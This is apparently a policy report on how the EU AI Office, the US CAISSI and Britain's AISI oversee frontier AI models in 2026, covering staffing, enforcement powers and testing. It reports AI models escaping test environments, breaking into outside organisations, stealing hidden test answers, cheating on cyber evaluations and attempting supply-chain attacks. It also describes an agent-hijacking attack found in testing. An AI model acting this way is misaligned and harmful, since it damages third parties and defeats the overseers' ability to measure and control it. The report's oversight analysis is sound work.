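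A company that does not sign the Code must still obey the Act and show by other means that it does. Christoph reports that the Commission promises signatories "increased trust" in its guidelines, while other companies can expect more requests and will have to answer them in more detail. Article 101 also requires the Commission to consider commitments under the Code when it sets a fine.

It makes sense for a small office to question companies more closely if they have promised less. The Code also gives staff specific commitments to check. However, a signature is the kind of credential that Meyer and Rowan expected overseers to accept at face value. If signing reduces scrutiny before anyone has checked whether a company follows the Code, the companies with the most to hide have the most reason to sign. So far, signing has not spared OpenAI and Anthropic scrutiny, and they are now the two companies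 closest to a formal investigation.

### Staff and expertise

Published staff figures for the Office seem to conflict, mostly because they count different things. In June 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the European Parliament that the Office employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). In July a Commission official told Soares that the Office had 145 staff, with 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* put the unit that evaluates the most advanced models at 36 people.

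The figures of 36, 38 and "over 40" probably all describe the safety unit, counted on different days or with different rules about whom to include. A case against a frontier developer would need lawyers as well as technical staff, so the fairest measure of enforcement capacity is the combined staff of the safety and compliance units, which was 72 people in July, or half the Office.

AP reported that month that the Office was expanding by another 38 people. Soares is more precise: the Commission has proposed 38 extra posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. (It is a coincidence that the safety team also has 38 people.)

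Christoph cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommended the Office have at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, written in autumn 2025, reports that Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 in the compliance and safety units. The right comparison for both figures is the 72 people in those two units, rather than 145. If all 38 proposed posts went to those units, they would have 110 people, about two-thirds of Pour Demain's figure and a little over half of Voss's.

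Hiring has also been slow. In autumn 2025 the Office had just over 125 staff and planned to recruit 35 more by the end of the year, which would have made about 160. It was still 15 short of that the following July. Transformer gives several reasons:

- Recent job postings offered between $55,000 and $120,000. EU staff pay little tax, and this would be a good salary in most sectors, but technical staff at leading AI companies can easily earn over a million dollars. The Commission's rigid pay scales leave little room to bid for them.
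- Recruitment takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait.
- Staff have to be EU citizens, and there is informal pressure to balance the 27 nationalities.

Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models but has no legal powers over developers, can pay more than usual civil service rates and hires people of nearly all nationalities. It started with £100 million, compared with €46.5 million for the Office. At least two of the Office's staff moved to the institute in 2025, though the Office's safety unit had earlier hired a researcher from the institute, as well as others from Oxford and Google.

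The Office may still appeal to the people whom Gailmard and Patty call zealots, because it now has far more legal influence over developers than its British rival. The two departures came before it had any enforcement powers. If the budget provides the new posts, it should become clearer in 2027 whether those powers have made it easier to recruit or keep staff.

The Office can get some of the expertise it cannot hire from outside advisers. In June 2026 the Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts for two-year terms, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Members can alert the Office to systemic risks and advise it on how to evaluate models. The membership list in the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* includes people from the United States, Britain, Canada and China, whom the Office could not employ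 as staff. Most members work in universities, and the rest in public bodies, independent research or civil society, so their advice is more independent of the industry than help from developers would be. But they have other jobs and cannot replace staff who work on a case every day.

Access to the models has been another weakness. The Next Web reported in July that the Office and its outside evaluators had struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Since August the Office has been able to compel access, which should help more than hiring a few extra staff. It also appointed Alessandro Abate of Oxford as lead scientific adviser to support testing. The Commission announced his appointment in August 2026, more than a year and a half after applications closed in December 2024.

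### The August requests

The Office used its new powers for the first time on 24 August 2026, about three weeks after it gained them. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) and *AI Round-Up* (Wright, 2026) both give this date. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers.

The EU had sent companies the information requests by 26 August, when Borak (2026) reported them in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. Mondaq's date of 29 August therefore cannot be right. It may come from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen published that weekend, which AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) quoted.

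The Commission sent two sets of questions, one of them to some of the developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen described that set in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It asked how these companies protect their models and physical infrastructure to prevent people or an AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give to outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor use of a model after release. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, and said that some providers had received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them for months.

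The other set went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright and training data. The Act requires every provider to publish a summary of its training data, but many had published very little or nothing. According to Virkkunen, the Commission wrote to companies that had not published the required form or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

In the copyright round, the Office mostly checked whether a document existed. That is a reasonable place to start, because a company that has published nothing has plainly not complied, and a small team can check 30 websites quickly. The check would become a formality if the Office accepted any completed form, as the EU's chemicals agency did for years with companies' safety files. The security questions are about practice, so they are harder to satisfy with a document, but the answers are still self-reported. The Dutch hospital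 inspectors found gaps by comparing what managers and staff told them on site, which the Office cannot do with a questionnaire.

According to Mätzler, both sets were titled "Simple request for information" but were less simple than that suggests. Euractiv reports that if a company does not answer, the Commission can send a further request, and the company risks a fine for silence only after that. A company can therefore delay its answer for a while without risking a fine.

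### The summer's incidents

By the time the requests went out, two developers had admitted that their models had attacked other organisations. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test at OpenAI, two models exploited a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The Next Web reports that they did this to steal the hidden answers to the test.

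Anthropic disclosed at the end of the month that Claude, its AI model, had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* attributes Anthropic's case to a setup error by a testing partner, Irregular, though news reports often describe both cases as escapes. The error gave Claude real internet access when it should have been working in a simulation, and Claude then got in through weak passwords and poorly protected services.

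Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to officials quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, complained to The Next Web that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". Both accounts could be true, since the Commission could have known before the Parliament did.

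The Office received no formal report of some other incidents. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported in September that OpenAI had not filed a report about an incident involving RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers said that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit a flaw. OpenAI had also not reported a case in which its agents turned a German-language website into an improvised discussion forum.

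OpenAI did not necessarily break the law in either case. The Act requires companies to report "serious" incidents without undue delay, but it is unclear how serious an incident has to be. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face attack qualified as serious but that future incidents may not. If each company decides what counts, the Office will tend to receive reports of incidents that would have become public anyway. Early in September the Commission publicly warned developers to take reporting seriously. Publishing a threshold with examples would be more effective, because companies could no longer claim that the law was vague.

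### Whether the Act covers testing

In October the Commission asked both companies further questions. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, the Office had judged the documents they supplied voluntarily insufficient. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Office requested more details of the breaches and asked whether they had affected organisations in the EU. According to KultureGeek, it also asked how many incidents there had been and how the companies had changed their risk assessments since. The replies arrived on 24 November.

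The Act may not apply to these events, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews, sets out both sides. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, says the Act plainly does not apply to development and testing, and that its drafters never imagined agents escaping during tests. Scannell thinks it is a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent has escaped.

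A Commission official, speaking anonymously, agreed that the Office would not enforce the Act during testing. But the official argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

This argument is stronger against OpenAI than against Anthropic. If none of the three organisations that Claude entered had any connection with the EU, the EU market may not have been affected, which is presumably why the Commission asked where they were. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but that phrase seems to describe trials that a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory, which neither company meant to do.

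The Commission has another argument that does not depend on where the victims were. Article 55 obliges providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks that come from developing them, as KultureGeek points out, and Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The breach would then be the company's poor preparation, and the hacking would only be evidence of it. This argument looks stronger because it relies on a duty stated in the Act and would apply equally to a near miss. It still has to overcome the exemption, which covers only activity before a model goes on sale, so it would be easiest to make about a model that was already on sale when the company tested it.

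Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month, or possibly in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. That was still the position two days later, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

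A loss in court would leave testing largely outside the Act, even though testing is when a developer first learns what a new model can do. The uncertainty already affects deterrence, because a company expects a much smaller penalty if its lawyers say that a fine for conduct during testing probably would not survive an appeal.

### Political pressure

The companies facing these questions are American, and the US government objects to European fines on American technology firms. In July 2026 the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. Soares reports that President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay a very big price. Bloomberg expects proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic to increase these tensions.

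The Commission still fined Google, which is some evidence that threats do not always stop it. It may also find these cases easier to defend. Bot Mutiny cites an Axios report that the US Federal Trade Commission also demanded documents on safety incidents from both companies on 14 October, which makes it harder to call a European investigation an attack on American business.

Pressure to ease the rules has also come from within Europe. On 8 July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), technical standards and national authorities were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The Next Web reports that most obligations for high-risk AI systems, such as those in sensitive products and services, have moved to 2027 and 2028.

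The Omnibus did not delay the Office's powers over general-purpose models, but gave the Office more work. Under the amended Act, the Office supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own model, as well as those inside very large platforms and search engines. Christoph, writing while the change was still a proposal, warned that it would make the staff shortage worse. The added work looks like what Pritchett and colleagues call premature load bearing. The change is defensible because one office can examine a model and the chatbot built on it together, but the new duties took effect before the budget for the 38 new posts did.

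Others want the Office to move faster. Five members of the European Parliament from several political groups wrote to the Commission on 18 May that its staffing plans did not match the Office's tasks. In a July open letter, researchers and civil society groups urged it to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Touzet wanted the Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, perhaps starting with cyber risks, and not to neglect biological risks just because no incident had drawn attention to them.

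Touzet is probably right about the first few months, but an early defeat would also shape expectations for later cases. If the Office can choose its first case, it might do better to start with an easier one, such as a company that has ignored repeated requests for its training-data summary, while it builds the argument about testing. The breach would be obvious and the facts simple. But such a company may well be small, and the largest developers would learn very little from a fine for a missing form about what would happen to them.

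### The Digital Services Act as a precedent

Christoph considers the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA) the closest precedent. The DSA requires very large online platforms to manage risks such as illegal content, and the Commission enforces it directly, as it does the rules for AI models.

| Step | Digital Services Act | AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Commission can enforce the rules | August 2023, for the largest platforms | 2 August 2026 |
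| First formal proceedings | December 2023, against X | None by 6 December 2026 |
| First fine | December 2025, €120 million for X | None by 6 December 2026 |

The Commission opened its first DSA case after about four months, and would match that pace if it opened proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic in December. On one day in March 2024, the Commission opened proceedings against the online retailer AliExpress and questioned eight platforms about AI risks to elections, as Business Recorder reported. CFG's *Enforcement spotlight* (2025) counted 19 enforcement actions under the DSA between May and autumn 2025, including four formal proceedings against pornography sites.

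The fines took much longer, with almost two years passing between the opening of the case against X and the first fine. By January 2025, members of the European Parliament were demanding faster action, and Virkkunen replied that the Commission needed "decisions that stand in court", according to Euronews (2025). A few months later Virkkunen also denied that the delays were political, as Brussels Signal's *EC will enforce digital laws against US tech companies says Commissioner Virkkunen* (2025) reported. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a case stays open because the Commission is being careful or because it is reluctant to act.

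At the same speed, an AI case opened around the end of 2026 would lead to a fine around the end of 2028. Developers replace their models much more often than every two years, so the fine would concern models that few people still used. The Office therefore has good reason to rely more on binding commitments and on its power to restrict a model, which could take effect while the model is still in use. Christoph argues that the early DSA proceedings made platforms take the law more seriously well before any fine, but offers no measurements.

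The AI Office also starts with some disadvantages. Christoph notes that the DSA team had more staff and years of experience in competition law, and that the maximum fine under the DSA is 6 percent of turnover, twice the maximum for AI models. But only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so 72 people may be able to oversee them more effectively than they could a larger industry.

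### How the Office looks against the six signs

The evidence is strongest on early action. The Office sent its copyright questions without a scandal to prompt them. Its safety questions are harder to interpret because they came a month after the Hugging Face attack became public. But they also covered outside evaluators and the theft of models by people, which suggests that staff had planned at least part of the exercise beforehand.

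Some evidence suggests that staff check what documents contain. They found OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary disclosures inadequate and asked for more. Mätzler writes that the Office "has done its homework", which carries some weight because Mätzler is a lawyer who represents the companies that have to answer. A compulsory evaluation of a model would be much stronger evidence, but the Office has not announced one.

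Pursuing OpenAI or Anthropic risks a dispute with Washington, and Europe also wants Anthropic's cooperation on cybersecurity. Pisonero Hernández reports that Anthropic has offered access to Mythos to the EU's cybersecurity agency, which supports the Commission's own cybersecurity staff. But the Office has only asked these companies questions, which take little more than lawyers' time to answer. None of its decisions has yet led to a fine or a delayed release for any developer.

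The Commission has given little public explanation of its reasoning. It has not named the companies it wrote to in August, and its most important legal argument, about models that escape from tests, became public through an anonymous official. Some secrecy is normal during an investigation, and a formal decision to open proceedings would be a natural time for the Commission to explain how it interprets the research exemption.

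It is too early to judge how the AI Office's staff divide their time between examining frontier models and the duties that the Omnibus added. Half of them work in the two most relevant teams, but outsiders cannot see how many hours go to each kind of work.

It is also too early to say whether the Office has changed what developers do. In September, shortly after the Commission's warning about incident reports, OpenAI announced an internal framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models more quickly. The Office may have contributed to that decision, but current and former employees of AI companies, journalists and independent researchers were all pressing for changes in the same weeks. The next serious incident at a developer will provide better evidence, particularly if the company could have kept it quiet.

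## Government AI testing bodies without legal powers in the United States and Britain

The United States and Britain have government bodies that look for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, in models that developers have agreed to let them test. The EU AI Office does similar technical work and can now compel a developer to hand over a model for testing, but the American and British bodies cannot compel developers to do anything. Both bodies date from 2023 and began with almost the same name and design. Since then the British government has funded its institute well and let it publish, while the White House has told the American one to stop publishing and has taken closer control of it.

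Since neither body is meant to regulate anyone, what matters is whether their testing is rigorous and whether anybody acts on the results.

### An American institute with three names

The US AI Safety Institute came out of a 2023 executive order by President Biden, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. It is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reports that officials said dropping "safety" reflected a shift towards innovation and standards. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump's preferred term for AI.

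Axios reports that the centre kept testing models after its first renaming, which had seemed likely to shift its focus from safety towards speeding up AI.

CAISI's access to models depends on agreements with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI made the first ones in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The centre also renegotiated the two older agreements to match the administration's priorities. All five cover testing before and after release. Developers often supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure what a model can do and not just how often it refuses.

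In the same announcement, NIST said that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations. The figure counts all completed evaluations, whether or not they were published, and some covered unreleased models. In late 2024 the centre and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published two joint reports, one on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one on OpenAI's o1, which AISI lists on its website. The centre also published an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek.

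### The June order and the end of public reports

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created a second route for testing. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency must develop benchmarks for deciding which models the order covers (Roll Call, *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*, 2026). The benchmarking is classified and concerns a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks (Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*). A model above the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", a term the order does not define (Latham & Watkins, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*).

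The developer of a covered model may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", organisations that get it early, partly to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. An earlier draft of the order reportedly had a 90-day window. The final order states that it does not require developers to obtain a licence or clearance.

Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* argues that voluntary testing could be close to mandatory in practice, because a company that refuses risks its reputation and may attract national security scrutiny. A developer that declines testing faces no fine, but the government has other ways to hurt a company. Earlier in 2026, the administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful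 purpose", according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while officials implemented the order. The article, republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. They said the instruction came from officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and that the White House had also told the centre to take down its May announcement. CAISI kept testing models internally. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

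The administration finished its testing framework by the 1 August deadline, according to Semafor, and briefed selected companies three days later. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* reported that the administration did not plan to release the document. Axios expected it to set rules for early government access, including confidentiality, intellectual property and the risk of insider leaks. Companies the White House had not invited did not know what was in it. It was also unclear whether any foreign government would count as a trusted partner.

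The centre seems to have stayed silent after its original reason for doing so had passed. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which carries an AP investigation, reports that it had still not resumed publishing by early November, three months after the framework was ready. AISI did publish one of the centre's findings in London in July, in the two bodies' joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The assessment found that Kimi K3 was behind the leading closed American models at cyberattacks, a result Washington had little reason to hide.

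### Whether secrecy and White House control make sense

There is a good argument for some secrecy, since a detailed report on how a model breaks into networks could help people who want to do the same. Londoño (2026), who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, accepts in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* that some details should stay classified, but sees no such reason to hide which models the framework covers or what criteria testers use. Outsiders who don't know what a model had to pass learn very little from the fact that it passed, and they may suspect that a company did well because of its political connections.

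British practice supports Londoño's distinction. AISI regularly publishes results on AI cyberattacks, the subject that the American order treats as most sensitive, and works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. So a government can protect security without stopping its testers from publishing. The risk of a leak is a reason for the American centre to edit its reports carefully, but hardly a reason to publish nothing, even if the United States has more to lose, as American officials might argue, because most of the leading developers are there.

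According to CNA, The Information reported in October 2026 on a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department, although Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had six months earlier invited both men to help manage the centre. In November two former officials told AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

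ABC News reports that some people think this will bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. A testing body without legal powers can achieve something only by persuading people who have power, so being close to the president could help CAISSI more than it would help an agency that can issue its own orders.

Critics worry that the White House could change or bury CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. It could also slant them against a company it dislikes. Outsiders could not easily detect either if the centre publishes nothing. While its reports stay secret, CAISI also has few ways to win the outside support that Carpenter saw as the source of an agency's independence.

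OpenAI has urged the government to give the centre more resources and responsibilities, and has talked with officials about preserving the centre's power, according to Hindustan Times. A company may well prefer a familiar civilian tester to security officials who could slow its releases. That is a reason to watch the relationship, but OpenAI's support is weak evidence of capture, because a competent tester would also be good for the public.

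### Money, directors and Congress

The White House forced Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign in April 2026 after four days as director of CAISI. Some officials thought the administration's feud with Anthropic was the reason. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as the centre's acting director. Gailmard and Patty's model suggests that these departures will deter the people the centre most needs, because CAISI now seems to offer its leaders little job security or influence over policy.

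The centre gets $10 million a year, the same as in the previous two financial years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. For comparison, METR, the nonprofit model evaluator, raised around $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026. Kratsios told Congress in July that the centre could use more money. He said the experts it needs can easily earn more in the private sector, and he wanted to recruit them for temporary "tours of duty". Short postings would help with hiring, but a centre that relied on them would keep losing people who knew its methods.

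Congress is considering a bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican representative, that would give the centre a basis in law. At present the executive branch can rename or reorganise it at will. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to provide the money each year. It would also rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

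Obernolte called $20 million insufficient and proposed an amendment to provide $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many critical technical experts the centre could hire. The cap could matter as much as the budget, since extra money is of limited use if the centre can't hire the people it needs to do the testing.

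In July the bill had passed only the committee. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing. A law would make it harder to abolish the centre, but it would not by itself guarantee that staff could publish. An administration can reverse the course of an agency with far stronger legal protection, as happened at the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

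Britain's institute also has no law of its own and is part of a government department. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. More than two years later, the institute still relies on those companies' consent to test their models.

The British government has given its testers much more money. AP put CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's, which implies that the British institute gets roughly $80 million a year. Flexible rules on pay and nationality have also helped AISI recruit. By February 2024, it had hired leaders from Google DeepMind and Oxford, along with 23 other researchers. By that May, its technical team had more than 30 people. In October 2025, GCHQ's former head of AI, Adam Beaumont, became interim director, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*.

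Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has agreements with several developers, including Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and works with Anthropic and OpenAI. It had studied more than 30 frontier systems by December 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Developers have sometimes voluntarily given it access before the EU could get it. AISI published an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, while the EU AI Office was still struggling to get access to Mythos that summer. The EU could not yet compel access, so the difference was probably due to expertise and trust.

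AISI publishes a great deal, including results that developers would not have chosen to advertise. In September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, carried out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models did. (Such an attack tampers with software that other people then install.)

In July 2026 AISI found that models had cheated in all of its evaluations of cyber capability. It also found that limits on computing power can make a model look less capable than it is. Either problem can cause means-ends decoupling, in which an honest testing programme is carried out but doesn't achieve its purpose.

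Testing can itself cause harm. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one of its routine cyber evaluations. It then published an account of its new security measures and an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack. An institute that only wanted to look competent would have had good reason not to disclose the incident. But the incident shows that even a well-funded testing body can lose control of the models it is testing.

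### The December cyber test

On 1 December 2026 AISI announced that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had beaten Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. In April, Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an earlier and much weaker network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI had deliberately built an attack route into that network but did not build one into Zero Energy, whose security design the NCSC helped to review.

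Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the test, which used the network of a fictional research company with separate corporate, management and research systems. A model started with a computer that could reach the network, but it had no login details. It had to find its own way to recover a scrambled copy of the research administrator's password, which would give it control of those systems. AISI saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools.

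| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

AISI spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would beat it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Even a well-funded institute will have trouble keeping up if a test takes five months to build and a model beats it almost at once.

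The result is weaker evidence about attacks on real companies. Nobody was defending the network, AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and one important Windows protection was not running. A setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. AISI, quoted in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, described this as an unintended "position of assumed compromise", meaning the test began as if an attacker had already got part of the way in. But the older model failed under the test's conditions, so the result is still good evidence of rapid progress.

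AISI published these limits with the result, and the NCSC used the findings immediately. Peter Haigh, its deputy chief technology officer, told organisations to fix weaknesses within hours, not days, and to disconnect old systems they could not monitor or repair, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Haigh acknowledged that none of the advice was new, only more urgent. This is probably the clearest case of another public body acting on AISI's work. However, the advice was only for possible victims of an attack, not for OpenAI, which had already released versions of the models with safeguards.

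### Whether testing has changed a release

No evaluation by either body is publicly known to have delayed or stopped a model's release. Both have led developers to improve their products.

The best-documented American example comes from OpenAI, whose *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI tested the company's ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. CAISI found two security flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker because of other protections, then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer systems available to the agent and impersonate the user on websites. OpenAI presents the exercise as one in which outside testers find weaknesses and the company quickly fixes them.

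The testing was skilled and found a real danger that a check of OpenAI's documents would have missed. But CAISI had early access to the product and found the flaws only in testing after its release. OpenAI also had a strong reason to fix them, because they put its own customers at risk. The example is weak evidence of what a company would do if testers found a problem that was expensive to fix or that meant postponing a launch.

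Britain's record is similar. OpenAI credits joint work with AISI for stronger safeguards against biological misuse. Across the industry, the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. AISI still found some weakness in every system it tested. It may deserve some of the credit for the improvement, but developers were also working on their safeguards for their own reasons.

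The known decisions to hold a model back or add safeguards came mostly from the developers. Anthropic at first gave Mythos only to selected organisations. OpenAI strengthened its protections for Astra after its own tests could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in the company's safety framework. Government testers may have influenced such decisions privately, as companies could take their advice without disclosing it.

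The US government has also restricted Anthropic's models directly. Londoño treats the export controls on Fable and Mythos as a case of the administration judging a model unsafe to release. It is unclear whether CAISI's testing played any part in those controls. If it did, the centre's findings can have serious consequences through other agencies' powers, and it would be more important to know how the centre reaches them.

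Testing a model only in the last few weeks before release is also too late to prevent accidents that happen months earlier. METR has argued since January 2025 that models can be dangerous before a company deploys them, and the attacks that began in OpenAI's and Anthropic's test environments in 2026 support this argument.

### What a company can withhold

METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 shows that outsiders can learn a lot about a company with its consent, but that the company can then keep much of it from everyone else. From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They saw internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed employees, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

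The result appeared on 5 November as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to the use of AI, though that figure was very uncertain.

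The agreement let Anthropic remove any non-public information from the published version. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose whether Anthropic had removed material that mattered to those conclusions. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR concluded that the public would have to trust its judgement more than was ideal.

The blogger Zvi pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one of the removed parts was an analysis of what might slow progress. METR reported that it had seen no sign of a major obstacle over the next 12 months, although it was not confident. That may be the most worrying finding in the assessment, and readers cannot check the reasoning behind it.

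Anthropic had a serious argument for removing the evidence. Co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that explaining what drove the speed-up could give other developers a "roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. In the same statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish also called the information commercially sensitive and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Both reasons may be sincere, but because either could justify the same deletions, an outsider can't tell how much Anthropic removed for safety and how much for business.

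METR needed Anthropic's consent for its work, but its findings were still unflattering. It had also read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report, and said that the public version understated how fast development was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public at the time. METR can probably be blunt more easily because the companies don't pay it for its work, but they do let it use their models for free, and it needs their permission to return.

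Requiring a company's consent does not always lead to heavy redaction. Earlier in 2026, METR assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions it notes, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. What the public learns therefore depends on the company, the subject and the terms the evaluator negotiated beforehand.

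Government testers could insist on the right to publish their overall conclusions and the right to disclose when a company has removed important evidence, both of which METR had. When NIST announced its May agreements, it mentioned information-sharing and voluntary product improvements but neither of these rights. The rights would not be enough for CAISI, because its own government keeps it from publishing.

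Compulsory powers like the EU's would solve only part of the problem. A regulator with those powers can see evidence that a company would prefer to hide, and can return even if the company no longer wants it to. But regulators also protect trade secrets and dangerous information, so the public might see no more than it saw of METR's evidence. The advantage is that a regulator with the authority to act would have seen all the evidence.

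### The two bodies against the six signs

| Sign | CAISSI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Acts before a scandal | Yes, testing since 2024 | Yes, more than 30 systems by late 2025 |
| Checks substance | Yes in 2025; outsiders can no longer tell | Yes, and publishes its methods |
| Changes what firms do | Security fixes, no known delay | Stronger safeguards, no known delay |
| Gives staff time to the task | Unknown | Much of it, alongside other research |
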